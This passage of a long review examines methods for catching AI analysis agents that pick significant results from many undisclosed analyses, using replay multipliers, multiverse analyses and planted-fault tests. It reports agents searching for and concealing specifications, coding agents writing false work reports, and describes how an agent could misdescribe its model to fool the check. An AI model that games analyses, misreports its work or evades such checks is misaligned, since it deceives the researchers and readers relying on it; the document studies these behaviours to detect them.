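The agents were also inconsistent. GPT-6-Luna corrected only 58% of its significant results, and no agent returned the corrected p-value as its main one. The opening of the report included the corrected p-value for 7% to 25% of significant results, depending on the agent, so a reader who stopped there would usually have seen only the misleading uncorrected one.

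These corrections can also discard real effects. On 49 simulated datasets with a true effect, GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis each time. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 cases and made no correction in the other 9. Its own approach kept 30 of the 49 effects, whereas correcting for the selection of that analysis kept 39.

### When the multiplier is wrong

The method can detect selection by the agent but not by the user, because it assumes the prompt was written without regard to the data. If the user has already seen an effect among younger workers and tells the agent to study only them, the agent follows that instruction in every replay. Then a₁ and a₀ are both close to 1, and so is the multiplier, even though the user chose the sample based on the results.

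The same problem arises when an operator runs an agent twenty times and keeps the best report, because replaying the agent measures only the agent's own selection and misses the operator's. If a script chose the report, a checker could in principle replay the whole pipeline, but each replay would require twenty agent runs.

The data must also consist of independent units. In a simple survey, each respondent is a unit. In the immigration data, everyone surveyed in a country at the same time shares one immigration level, so the researchers sampled whole countries. Only 46 countries were available, and each subsample contained 16 of them (35%), far more than the small fraction the theory calls for. The current method doesn't cover time series or spatial data, where neighbouring observations depend on one another.

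Another assumption is that the agent selects results from small datasets much as it does from the full one. This can fail when a competing effect is real. Suppose the training scheme has no effect on wages but does increase hours worked, with a typical t-statistic of 3 in the full data. An agent that reports the stronger result will choose wages only when the wage result is exceptionally strong, so the true multiplier is large. In subsamples a tenth of the size, the typical t-statistic for hours is only about 0.95. The agent will then choose wages much more readily, and the replays will underestimate the multiplier. Running more replays would reduce the noise in the estimate but not this bias.

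The agent must also repeat its original analysis in enough replays to allow an estimate. A vague prompt such as "find me something interesting" can lead to a different analysis in almost every replay, as it did in the 19 cases without an estimate.

The method can't detect p-hacking through the choice of standard errors. Two analyses match if they have the same statistical model and null hypothesis, even if they calculate standard errors differently. An agent could therefore try several kinds of standard error and report the one that gave the smallest p-value, and the replays would still count as matches. Gunsilius and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen and leave it for later work. The assumption is doubtful, since Claude Code used clustered standard errors much less often when it was told to confirm the immigration hypothesis.

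### Trusting the agent's description

Code can draw the subsamples, calculate the p-values and sort them, but deciding whether two analyses are the same takes judgment. Agents write different scripts and use different variable names for identical models, so comparing the text of the code would miss most matches. Gunsilius and colleagues leave the decision to the agent. After each replay, the agent describes the model and null hypothesis it used. It sees the original agent's description only after that, so it can't tailor its own to fit, and then judges whether the two match.

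The formal guarantee requires working code, an accurate description and correct matching. Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "Trust your agent" and argue that an agent good enough to carry out an analysis should also be able to explain it. But the method was attractive because agents' accounts of their own selection were unreliable, and it still relies on an agent to report which regression it ran, though not why it chose that regression.

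Evidence from software work gives some reason for caution. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the session records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them, the most common fault was overstating success. By contrast, *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) found that agents rarely took a shortcut and then reported the job as done. Most of the 14 configurations never did so in 12 runs. Neither study tested descriptions of statistical models, so neither gives an error rate for this step.

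False matches do more damage than missed ones. If the agent overlooks one true match in five in both groups, a₁ and a₀ fall by the same proportion and the corrected p-value doesn't change. False matches make the two groups look more alike. Suppose the reported p-value is 0.03 and the agent truly picks the analysis behind it in 10% of favourable replays and 0.3% of unfavourable ones, roughly the rates in the simulated trials. The corrected p-value should be 0.51. If the agent also declares a match in 5% of the replays where there is none, the corrected p-value falls to 0.08, and most of the evidence of selection disappears.

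Models may well make this kind of error. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) had a language model judge whether session logs supported agents' claims about their work. In a sample of 99 claims that simple rules could not settle, the model accepted 66 and a human coder accepted 36. Matching analyses is a different task, but similar leniency in it would hide selection.

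For the minimum-wage data, Gunsilius and colleagues had GPT-6.1-Sol review the matches that GPT-6-Luna declared. They gave the reviewer the descriptions, the codebook and some facts about the data, and told it not to infer missing details from the code. It could therefore catch a bad comparison between two accurate descriptions but was unlikely to catch an inaccurate description. An agent that always described the standard specification, whatever it had run, would appear to make the same choice every time and get a multiplier of about 1.

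A checker could partly verify a match by running the original script and the replay's script on the same subsample and comparing the estimates. Two ways of estimating the same model can give slightly different numbers, so a difference wouldn't prove that the match was false. But a large difference would be a reason to read both scripts, and finding it wouldn't depend on the agent's account of its work.

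### The cost of replaying

Running the agent takes up nearly all of the running time. In some of the experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the chosen script took to run. The procedure therefore runs the script on every subsample first and replays the agent only on the subsamples where a replay is needed. Using a small pilot to choose how to divide the replays between the two groups cut the number needed for a given precision by a factor of three to five.

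Correcting a single p-value still took 1,000 replays for the immigration result and about 3,000 for each minimum-wage result. If one agent run takes ten minutes, 1,000 replays take about 167 hours of agent time, though they can run in parallel. Using fewer replays makes the corrected p-value less precise. In a simulation with a known selection rule, its 95% interval was 0.44 wide on average with 25 replays per group and 0.07 wide with 1,000 per group.

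The checker also needs the original prompt, data, tools and model version. A company that runs its own agents can keep these, but a journal might receive the paper after the model's developer has withdrawn that version. Replay is therefore more practical for a few important results than for screening every submission.

### Selection without bad faith

A multiplier above 1 shows that the agent's choice varied with the p-value, but not why. The agent may have searched for a small p-value because the user asked for one, or it may have responded to something correlated with significance. For example, an agent might always choose the outcome with the fewest missing values. It would then choose wages more often in subsamples with more complete wage data. If the effect is real, those subsamples will also tend to give smaller p-values for wages, so the multiplier will rise even if the agent never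 looked at an estimate before choosing.

The multiplier also doesn't depend on what the agent told the reader. In its minimum-wage report, GPT-6.1-Sol said it had tried 26 specifications and included a correction. If it had made the same choices but left out the count and the correction, its multiplier would still have been about 2. A checker therefore has to read the report as well as replay the agent, because the replay can't show whether the agent disclosed its search.

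## Comparing the reported result with many alternative analyses

A checker that can't replay the agent may still have the data and the research question. It can then run other analyses the agent could reasonably have reported and see how unusual the reported result is. This is a multiverse analysis, which runs all the defensible specifications, or a broad sample of them, and shows the spread of results. The usual plot is a specification curve, which sorts the estimates from smallest to largest and marks the choices behind each one.

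### A multiverse of eight

Suppose the checker finds three open choices in the job-training study, each with two defensible options. The sample can be all workers or those under 30, the wage can be monthly or hourly, and the model can include or omit a control for region. That makes eight specifications (2 × 2 × 2). The table sorts them by estimate, as a specification curve does.

| Sample | Wage | Region control | Estimate | p |
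|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | Monthly | Yes | +0.3% | 0.85 |
| All ages | Monthly | No | +0.6% | 0.71 |
| All ages | Hourly | No | +1.1% | 0.48 |
| All ages | Hourly | Yes | +1.4% | 0.35 |
| Under 30 | Monthly | No | +1.7% | 0.42 |
| Under 30 | Monthly | Yes | +2.2% | 0.27 |
| Under 30 | Hourly | No | +3.4% | 0.09 |
| Under 30 | Hourly | Yes | +4.1% | 0.03 |

The agent reported the last row, which has the largest estimate and the only significant p-value. The median estimate is 1.55%, well under half the reported one. The choice of age group matters most. Estimates for workers under 30 average 2.85%, compared with 0.85% for all ages, while controlling for region moves the average by only 0.3 percentage points. All eight estimates are positive, so a reader who looked only at signs would call the result robust.

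### Honest teams disagree

An unusual result is weak evidence of misconduct because honest analysts often get different results from the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes the best-known example, in which Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The 73 teams in the immigration study by Breznau and colleagues (2022) disagreed even on the sign of the effect. Bertran and colleagues attribute such differences to many reasonable decisions that add up, not to error or a lack of expertise.

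These studies take too much work to serve as a routine check. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports that one study with 164 finance teams took about 27 person-years.

### 4,946 AI analyses and an auditor

Bertran and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI analysts. Each analyst received a dataset, a hypothesis and a definition of the quantity to estimate, and made all other choices itself. The three datasets were the soccer data, data from a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and US election surveys, which were used to test a hypothesis about television news and political views.

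Four models analysed the data under five prompts. One prompt was neutral, one called the hypothesis probably false, and one told the analyst to assume it was true. The fourth asked for an exhaustive search for the defensible specification that most supported the hypothesis. The fifth repeated that request more forcefully and told the analyst not to mention it in the report.

An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read each run's full transcript and report. It scored the run on criteria such as whether the method suited the data and whether the conclusion followed from the estimate. A run passed if the auditor found at most minor issues and the report contained all the required numbers. Of the 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed and 1,643 (33%) failed. The table shows the share that failed under each prompt.

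| Analyst model | Probably false | Neutral | Assumed true | Search | Search and conceal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 29% | 21% | 39% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8% | 5% | 3% | 41% | 48% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 19% | 17% | 33% | 57% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31% | 29% | 31% | 82% | 84% |
| All four | 21% | 23% | 22% | 53% | 57% |

Runs failed more than twice as often when the prompt asked for a search. But 43% of the runs with instructions to search and conceal it still passed, even though the auditor had their transcripts. The number of failures also doesn't measure how many searches the auditor detected, because most of the Qwen failures came from truncated reports and misidentified variables, and none of the auditor's printed criteria covers whether the results influenced the choice of analysis. However, the auditor mentioned specification search much more often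 in the runs it rejected.

The auditor, Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analyst models, although Bertran and colleagues describe the auditor as distinct from them. Its runs as an analyst had the lowest overall failure rate. Two of the researchers reviewed a subset of runs by hand and found no major disagreements with the auditor.

The analyses that passed still varied widely, with estimates in the election data ranging from negative to positive. The conclusions also still depended on the prompt. The share of passing runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical and most confirmation-seeking prompts by 34 percentage points in the election data and 66 in the programming trial. Screening reduced the differences in p-values between prompts but did not remove them.

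The prompts steered the analysts through ordinary choices. In the programming trial, analysts told to search and conceal removed outliers much more often than sceptical ones. In the soccer data, they were less likely to use standard errors that allow for repeated observations of the same player, and in the election data they tended to omit the survey weights. Some of these choices are worse than others, but enough passed the auditor to leave a large gap between the prompts.

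### Sound analyses and a biased choice

The auditor examined one run at a time, so it can't detect an operator who keeps the best of many runs. If the auditor passes supportive and unsupportive runs equally often, that operator is no more likely to be rejected than an honest analyst who ran only one analysis.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave Claude Code four questions, on immigration and welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. For each question, 20 agents had a prompt stating one belief and 20 had a prompt stating the opposing belief. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten specifications and picked one of the 100 as its main finding.

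GPT-5.4 reviewed a summary of each chosen specification and passed 137 of the 160 (86%). The pass rate did not differ significantly between agents with opposing beliefs on any of the four questions. Among the immigration analyses that passed, the two sides still differed by 2 percentage points in their average estimate of how much welfare support changes with each one-point rise in the immigrant share. The gap between human teams with opposing views was 2.8 points. The agents' estimates were nearly identical in the first round, diverged as each side chose what to try next, and diverged further when the agents picked their main findings.

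Three human experts with PhD-level statistical training each judged the same 40 analyses, and a majority passed 31 of them (78%). The AI reviewer agreed with the majority on 28 of the 40 (70%). Chance alone would produce roughly that much agreement if one reviewer passed 86% of analyses and the other independently passed 78%. So the experiment shows that both kinds of reviewer accept most of these analyses, but it gives little evidence that they agree on which ones are faulty.

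The size of the steering effect may depend on the protocol. Stated beliefs barely moved the estimates in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, and Gunsilius and colleagues report that the latest models appear robust to such personas. Miao and colleagues required every agent to run 100 specifications and reminded it of its perspective before each round, which gave the stated belief many more chances to affect the results.

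### The agentic bootstrap

Miao and colleagues also turned these logs into a test of a reported result. Their "agentic bootstrap" runs agents with different prompts on the same data, records every specification they try, and keeps those that pass an AI review. The reported result then gets an m-value (for "multiverse value"):

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses at or below the reported result, share at or above it)

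A small m-value means that few of the agents' analyses gave a result as extreme as the reported one. In the job-training table, one estimate in eight is at or above 4.1%, so m is 2 × 1/8, or 0.25. The most extreme of K analyses has an m-value of 2/K, which can't be below 0.05 unless the multiverse contains more than 40 analyses.

For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues used 60 agents, giving a third of them pro-immigration prompts, a third anti-immigration prompts and a third neutral prompts. Of about 6,000 specifications, 4,392 remained after review. The middle 95% of their z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9. Since a z-statistic beyond about ±1.96 is significant, the same dataset could support a significant result in either direction. The multiverse cost about $100.

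Miao and colleagues then compared the distribution of the agents' results with 897 specifications that 42 human teams had reported. If the human results were typical draws from the same distribution, 5% would have m-values below 0.05, but 13.5% did. The share was 40% among significant human results and 16.7% among the agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

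There are other explanations. Only about 80% of the human specifications used a type of model that the agents had also used, and honest teams that use a wider range of methods will have more results in the tails of a distribution produced by a narrower range. The review had also removed weak specifications from the agents' results, while the human results included every one with a usable z-statistic. Some extreme human results may therefore come from standard errors that the reviewer would have rejected.

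To test whether the m-values depended on the model, Miao and colleagues rebuilt the multiverse with Codex. The two sets of m-values had a rank correlation of 0.93, but this is limited evidence that the choice of model doesn't matter. Each pair of m-values comes from the same human z-statistic, so two multiverses with the same centre would rank the results similarly even if one was much wider. Agreement on which results fall below 0.05 is a better test, and the two versions agreed on 93% of the results. If each version put 13.5% of the results below 0.05, about a quarter of the results below 0.05 in one version would not be below it in the other.

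The m-value also depends on the prompts. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding an extremely anti-immigration persona could make a strongly negative result look ordinary, even with the result and the data unchanged. Suppose 20 of 1,000 analyses are at least as negative as the reported one, so m is 2 × 20/1,000, or 0.04. If the new persona adds 500 analyses and 40 of them are that negative, m rises to 2 × 60/1,500, or 0.08. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that anyone who reports an m-value must fix and report the prompts and models used to compute it. The m-value also differs from the selection multiplier, which holds the prompt fixed and varies the data.

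### Reanalysing published papers

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao use one agent to list the open choices in a published paper. Before any estimate exists, a second agent rates every option and fixes the method for calculating p-values. A third runs the valid combinations, and a fourth reviews the code before anyone reads the results.

They applied this to ten papers from a management journal, producing 1,755 estimates. The share of valid specifications that kept both the published sign and significance ranged from 0% to 78%. Five of the papers contained robustness claims that their own data did not support. Each paper took hours of agent time and cost tens of dollars to check.

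*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) extended the approach to 324 papers and 62,409 specifications. For claims of an effect in a particular direction, an average of 68% of specifications kept the published sign, but only 25% also had a p-value below 0.10. For 16% of these claims, a single analytic choice mattered so much that the claim held in at least half of the specifications under one option and in at most 10% under another.

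These low figures do not show that three quarters of the findings are wrong. The agents had the authors' data for only 8 of the 324 papers and rebuilt the data for the rest from databases, sometimes with substitutes. They reproduced the main estimate for 42% of the directional claims. On average, 41% of specifications supported a claim when its main estimate was reproduced, compared with 14% when it was not, so part of the fragility may come from the rebuilt data. Gao and Xiao add that even a real effect may stop being significant when an alternative specification is noisier or estimates a different quantity, and that no study is likely to hold in every defensible specification.

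Among reproduced claims, support also fell as the analyses differed more from the published one. When the agents recalculated the p-values using their fixed method, the papers' own specifications supported the claim in 81% of cases. Support averaged 64% with one choice changed and 47% with three or more changed. Searching for a significant result would produce this pattern, but so would choosing the most precise measure available.

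An AI reanalysis may also follow the published paper too closely. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse 180 published studies. For the 169 with usable estimates, it reached the original conclusion in 80% and came close to the original effect size in 24%. On 82 studies that people had also reanalysed, the model's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with those from the human reanalyses.

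The model had the paper and instructions to test its claim, while the human analysts may have been freer to choose their own approach. Giving the model only the abstract made little difference, and neither did asking for a supportive or a critical analysis. But even the abstract contains the published result. If agents use that result as a guide, their analyses will cluster around it, and it will look typical even if it came from searching through many analyses.

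### What an extreme result says about a search

An extreme result is fragile, but the probability that it came from a search also depends on how likely an honest analyst was to report it. Suppose 20% of agents search and always report the only significant specification in the job-training table. If the honest agents each pick one of the eight specifications at random, searchers produce 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), or 67%, of the reports of that row. But if hourly wages and a control for region are standard practice, and the scheme mainly served young workers, half of the honest agents might choose that row. The share from searchers would then fall to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%, even though the specification curve is the same.

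A reported result can fall in the middle of the alternatives even if the agent found it by searching through many outcomes. Suppose an agent tests nine outcomes in a randomised trial of a treatment that does nothing, and finds by chance that the treated group is less distressed. A checker then runs a multiverse analysis of distress, varying the controls and exclusions. In a randomised trial, such choices often change the estimate very little, and all the specifications reuse the same people, with the same chance difference between the groups. Most of the specifications may therefore be significant, and the reported one may sit in the middle. The multiverse would reveal the search only if it included the other eight outcomes, which the checker may not know the agent considered.

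### Who decides what is defensible

The outcome of the comparison also depends on which specifications the checker includes. If the training scheme was closed to anyone over 30, the four all-ages rows do not belong in the table, and one of the remaining four specifications is significant. If the scheme also affected only hourly pay, two rows remain, with estimates of 3.4% and 4.1% and p-values of 0.09 and 0.03. The reported result, an outlier among the original eight, is then one of two similar estimates. Bertran and colleagues accept that any definition of a reasonable analysis depends on the standards chosen, and they leave open how to evaluate AI judges that apply such a definition.

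When AI models list the alternative analyses, their shared tendencies affect which ones they include. In a pilot for *When AI Analysts Disagree*, 150 Claude agents tested six hypotheses about stock trading. Opus and Sonnet each consistently favored particular measures, and together the agents explored fewer kinds of choices than human teams had. Written AI reviews barely changed the spread of estimates. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports sharply reduced the spread, largely because the agents imitated those reports. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, by contrast, agents often explored more specifications than human teams, while their estimates mostly stayed close to the human range. A long list may therefore still lack some options that people would include.

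A human who draws up the list has habits too, and an author who draws it up has a reason to leave out unfavourable options. Having separate agents fix the list before any estimates exist, as Gao and Xiao do, prevents the checker from choosing options based on their results, but the agents may still share a mistaken idea of good practice.

A checker can measure how much its exclusions affect the result by restoring the original authors' choices. In Gao and Xiao's finance study, the auditing agent had sometimes rejected an option that the original authors used, or fixed a choice at a different option. Restoring the original options for 251 claims raised the average share of supportive specifications from 23% to 26%, so these exclusions explain little of the low support overall. They could still change the verdict on a single paper. In three of the ten management papers, the validating agent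 rejected the authors' main choice, and an author who disagrees with that judgment has good reason to reject the verdict too.

Publishing the list lets readers challenge individual options. Someone who knows that the training scheme excluded older workers can delete four rows and recount. Adding a model from another company may supply more options, but training may have led both models to omit some of the same ones. To find those, the checker needs people who know the field or a list of the analyses human teams have run on similar data.

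## Planted faults, clean controls and false alarms

Researchers measure a checker's recall by planting a known fault in a sound analysis, because nobody knows which ordinary papers report a result picked from many undisclosed analyses. They keep the original as a control, and the checker reads both versions without being told which is which. Its recall is the share of faulty versions it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of originals it flags.

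Matched pairs show whether the checker reacts to the fault or to something both versions share. Suppose it flags 90 of 100 faulty versions and 80 of the 100 originals. Its recall is 90%, but it must have flagged both versions in at least 70 pairs, so it flagged only the faulty version in at most 20.

A checker can also flag a faulty analysis for the wrong reason. Pradhan and Goley, whose models criticised every valid claim, had another model read each review and counted a detection only if the review identified the specific flaw. The flaw's position in the checker's list is also informative. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model searched for planted flaws in models that predict outcomes such as death. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and in 68 of those it listed the flaw first, among a median of four problems.

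Those 72 runs were three runs on each of 24 models, and the three always agreed, so the experiment amounts to 24 tests. The 95% interval for recall is 80% to 99%. Treating repeated runs as independent can make a difference look statistically significant when it isn't. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared ways of running an AI code review on eight cases, with three runs per case. A two-pass review found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and a one-pass review in 14, which gives p = 0.017 if all the runs are independent. Counted by case, the two-pass review did better on five and worse on none. If neither method were better, the chance of all five differences favoring the same one would be 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.0625. Kwon concluded that settling the question would take 12 to 25 cases, not more runs of the same eight.

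### Planting an omission

A researcher can plant a bug by changing a line of code. A hidden specification search is harder to plant because the fault is a mismatch between what the agent did and what it reported. Researchers can create this mismatch in two ways, which test different skills.

A faulty case and its clean control can share the same report and differ only in the run record. For example, two versions of a job-training study report the same estimate with p = 0.03, but one record contains a single planned specification and the other contains twenty. This pair tests whether a checker can use the record. In a second kind of pair, an agent runs twenty specifications and discloses them all, and the researcher then deletes the disclosure from one copy of the report. This pair tests whether the checker compares the record with the report.

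A test needs both kinds. A crude checker that flags any record with more than five models would get a perfect score on the first pair, but on the second it would flag both the honest and dishonest versions.

Editing a record by hand can also leave a gap in the timestamps, and the checker may notice that gap without ever detecting the search. Letting agents carry out real searches is safer. Bertran and colleagues' instruction to search and conceal produces such runs, although a run with that instruction may still contain no selection. Gunsilius and colleagues dictate the selection rule, which makes the label more certain but the search less natural.

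### Faults that are too easy to find

Planted faults are often cruder than natural ones. In one of Alharbi's examples, the original manuscript describes training on "distinct splits with no overlap", and the altered version describes training and evaluating on the same split. Few researchers who had made that mistake would describe it so plainly. The size of a fault also affects whether it is caught. In the clinical experiment, the model missed only the smallest of the planted reversals, in which a risk factor's effect had the wrong sign.

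Natural errors seem to be harder to find than planted ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 91 errors in 83 published papers, each serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model, o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%, while the best model in Xi and colleagues' test found 39.1% of planted errors. The two tests used different models, papers and scoring, so planting alone can't explain the gap. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on hardware designs, offers more direct evidence. Its synthetic faults hid the fact that reviewers were missing bugs, and it recommends using real defects where possible.

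A test that plants only one kind of fault can make a checker look perfect even if it misses other kinds entirely. In another of Dong's studies of CrossAudit, 74 correct scientific programs each came with a results file, a run log and a short report. Dong made a faulty copy of each set. The documents disagreed with one another in 49 copies, while the other 25 had the same wrong number in every document, such as a value 1,000 times too large. An ordinary program that traced each reported number to its source caught all 49 inconsistencies but none of the 25 consistent errors. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually after working out the right answer from the code.

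With a hidden search, as with the consistent errors, every document that mentions the reported estimate gives the same value. But that value is correct, so the calculation that exposed Dong's planted errors would confirm it.

### 1,858 tampered experiments

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise a flawed research design. They had a language model turn experiments from 981 machine-learning papers into proposals of about 1,000 words and then plant one flaw in each, changing a median of 2% of the text. In a fifth of the 1,858 pairs of original and flawed proposals, the flaw was a confounded comparison, where something else changes along with the method under test. In others, one method got more tuning than its rival, the metric didn't match the claim, or a method had access to data it should not have had. This last flaw, data leakage, appeared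 in only 2.8% of the pairs.

In the main test, a model had to choose the sounder of the two versions twice, with the order reversed the second time. It scored only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Opus 4.6 chose correctly in about 66% of individual presentations, but was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs. When a model was right in only one order, it was usually the order with the original first. Stronger models did better than weaker ones on every type of flaw.

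A checker seldom has a sound version of the same proposal for comparison, so Ebadian and colleagues also had models score each proposal alone, from 0 to 100. A pair counted as correct if the original received the higher score, which would happen half the time by chance. Opus 5 was again the best, at 68.8%. Every model's accuracy was 4 to 19 percentage points lower than when it chose between two versions. A model's success on a pair in one test correlated only weakly with its success on that pair in the other, at 0.17 to 0.26.

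Even this second test is easier than a checker's job, because the model only has to rank a proposal above its own twin. A checker has to apply one cut-off to analyses that vary in topic and quality. The test result is therefore neither a recall nor a false-alarm rate.

Judging by their explanations, the models often saw the flaw but misjudged its importance. Ebadian and colleagues examined 8,781 cases in which a model chose the sound version in one order and the flawed version in the other. In 85.5% of them, the explanation for the right choice identified the planted flaw. One model called an exclusion rule a red flag in one order and an ideal solution in the other. Another preferred a design that leaked information because the proposal disclosed the leak. Disclosure deserves credit when the fault is a hidden search, but it doesn't repair a leak. Some models also treated common practice as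 a sign of validity, as one would expect if they had learned the norms of the literature.

On a harder subset of 896 pairs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both improved when the prompt stated that one version contained a flaw, and improved further when it also gave the type of flaw. Such prompts can't be used to measure false alarms, because they state that a flaw exists.

Experts often disagreed with the labels. Validators with graduate training in machine learning compared the original and altered versions in 210 pairs, with the differences highlighted. Before learning which version had been altered, they preferred the original in 123 pairs and the altered version in 73, and could not decide in 14. Once they knew, they accepted the flaw as real and consequential in 166 pairs. After adjusting for the overrepresentation of hard pairs in the sample, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of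 the benchmark's flaws are valid. In most of the rejected pairs, the validators agreed that the method had changed but thought the new version might be a legitimate alternative or a trade-off.

Validators accepted 66% of the flaws that the three strongest models tested at the time had all missed, compared with 93% of those that at least two of them had found. Some of the models' apparent failures may therefore be disagreements about what is defensible. Only one validator examined each pair, so the study didn't measure how often two experts would agree.

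*Tampered ML* provides evidence about the ability to recognise when a plausible methodological choice undermines a conclusion. This skill is related to detecting specification search, which the paper does not test because proposals have no results yet, so nobody can have chosen a design based on its results.

### Precision when faults are rare

Tests of statistical code suggest that false alarms may be a bigger problem than missed faults. Dong cites Chelate and Heuer (2026), *The Replication Trap*, in which AI reviewers almost always caught the flaws planted in constructed statistical workflows but also flagged between 17% and 50% of the correct scripts. Dong does not report which models the study tested or how many scripts it used, so these rates are concerning but do not reliably estimate how current checkers perform. *RTLReviewBench* also found that reviewers of hardware code rarely missed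 bugs but routinely rejected correct designs.

How much this matters depends on how common faulty analyses are. If a share b of analyses is faulty, and the checker has recall r and false-alarm rate f, then

precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

The table applies this to a checker with 95% recall that reviews 1,000 analyses, 10% of which are faulty. The two columns use the ends of Chelate and Heuer's range.

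| | 17% false-alarm rate | 50% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty analyses flagged | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Sound analyses flagged | 153 of 900 | 450 of 900 |
| Precision | 38% | 17% |
| Faulty share of the analyses that pass | 0.7% | 1.1% |

A journal that rejected every flagged paper would stop 95 of the 100 faulty ones, but it would also reject 153 sound ones at the 17% false-alarm rate, or 450 at the 50% rate. The flags are helpful for deciding which analyses experts should read. At the 17% rate, experts would read 248 flagged analyses, including 95 faulty ones, whereas 248 picked at random would include about 25. At the 50% rate, they would have to read 545 to see the same 95, and a random pick of that size would include about 55.

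Triage helps only if the experts can tell which flags are right. They should be able to do this when the checker points to three unreported runs in a log, but not when it only labels a paper suspicious. The five faulty analyses that pass are a further risk if readers take a pass as proof that the analysis is sound.

Benchmarks often contain equal numbers of faulty and sound analyses, which can make precision look much better than it would be in use. With half the analyses faulty, the checker with 95% recall and a 17% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 85%. Estimating its precision on real submissions requires recall and the false-alarm rate separately, along with an estimate of the share of submissions that are faulty.

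For a journal to reject papers on flags alone with 90% precision, the false-alarm rate in this example would have to be about 1.2%. If a checker raises no false alarms on n independent sound analyses, its true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate of 1.2% would therefore take about 250 clean analyses with no false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues used 15 clean papers in each field, and a checker that raised no false alarms on 15 papers could still have a true rate of up to 18%.

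Measuring the share of flags that are wrong, as Zubeldia and colleagues do, can also mislead, because that share can rise even when a reviewer raises fewer false flags. Detailed instructions cut the number of clearly false flags GPT-5.5 raised on clean machine-learning papers from 12 to 9. But they cut its total flags from 131 to 69, so the share that was clearly false rose from 9% to 13%.

Some false alarms are avoidable. The largest improvement in *RTLReviewBench* came from requiring the reviewer to write its reasoning before its verdict. The study also recommends combining different models, or simulating the design to settle their disagreements, rather than asking one model repeatedly.

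### When the clean controls are faulty

A measured false-alarm rate is only as good as the controls. If some supposedly sound analyses contain real faults, the checker loses marks for finding them. With a contaminated share c of the controls, the measured rate is

(1 − c)·f + c·r

where r is the checker's recall on the faults the controls contain. Suppose a tester uses published papers as clean controls, and 20% of them hide a search. A checker that detects 60% of those searches and flags 5% of the truly sound papers would have a measured false-alarm rate of 16%. A useless checker that flagged 5% of all papers at random would have a measured rate of 5% and look three times as good.

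Dong read every flag on a clean item and found that some of these items contained real faults. In the study of scientific results, the auditor flagged 12 of the 74 clean items. Eight of these flags were correct, because Dong's own procedure had introduced mistakes into the items, such as a unit label that contradicted the code's documentation. The other four rested on wrong calculations or a nonexistent syntax error. Removing the eight defective items lowers the measured false-alarm rate from 16% to 6% (4 of 66).

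Contaminated controls don't explain every high false-alarm rate. In a companion study of datasets, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 67 of 140 clean items. For at least 48 of the 67, it made a claim that the file contradicted, such as a missing column or the wrong number of rows. Reading the flags shows whether the control or the checker is at fault, though no human rated the flags in this study.

Wrong labels among the planted faults have the opposite effect, because they lower measured recall. If 14% of the planted faults were not really faults, as Ebadian and colleagues estimate for their benchmark, a checker with 95% recall and a 17% false-alarm rate would appear to catch only 84% of faults.

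Reading the flags works less well for hidden searches. An expert can look up a flagged unit label, but if a checker flags a published paper for an undisclosed search and nobody kept the run record, reading can't settle whether the flag is right. Published papers are therefore poor controls for this fault. Analyses that researchers generate themselves are safer, with a plan that predates the data and a complete record of what the agent ran.

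### Should a flag decide anything?

An accurate false-alarm rate does not settle how a flag should be used. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, distinguishes two uses of AI in review. Integrity filtering checks whether research is what it claims to be, for example whether its code reproduces its numbers and its citations exist. Epistemic filtering uses signs such as preregistration, replication or robustness to judge whether the research is good. Hullman accepts the first and opposes the second where developers have not justified the link between the sign and the decision. Hullman surveyed 40 recent papers on AI and scientific evaluation and found that 23 tied machine-detectable signs to research quality.

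The specifications in a multiverse analysis are not a random sample from any well-defined population, so a claim that holds in 80% of them does not have an 80% chance of being true. Consistent results can also come from a shared fault, such as the same leaked data in every test. Signs of good science can conflict. Copernicus's model of the solar system was simpler than the Earth-centred one but initially less accurate, so a filter for accuracy would have rejected it.

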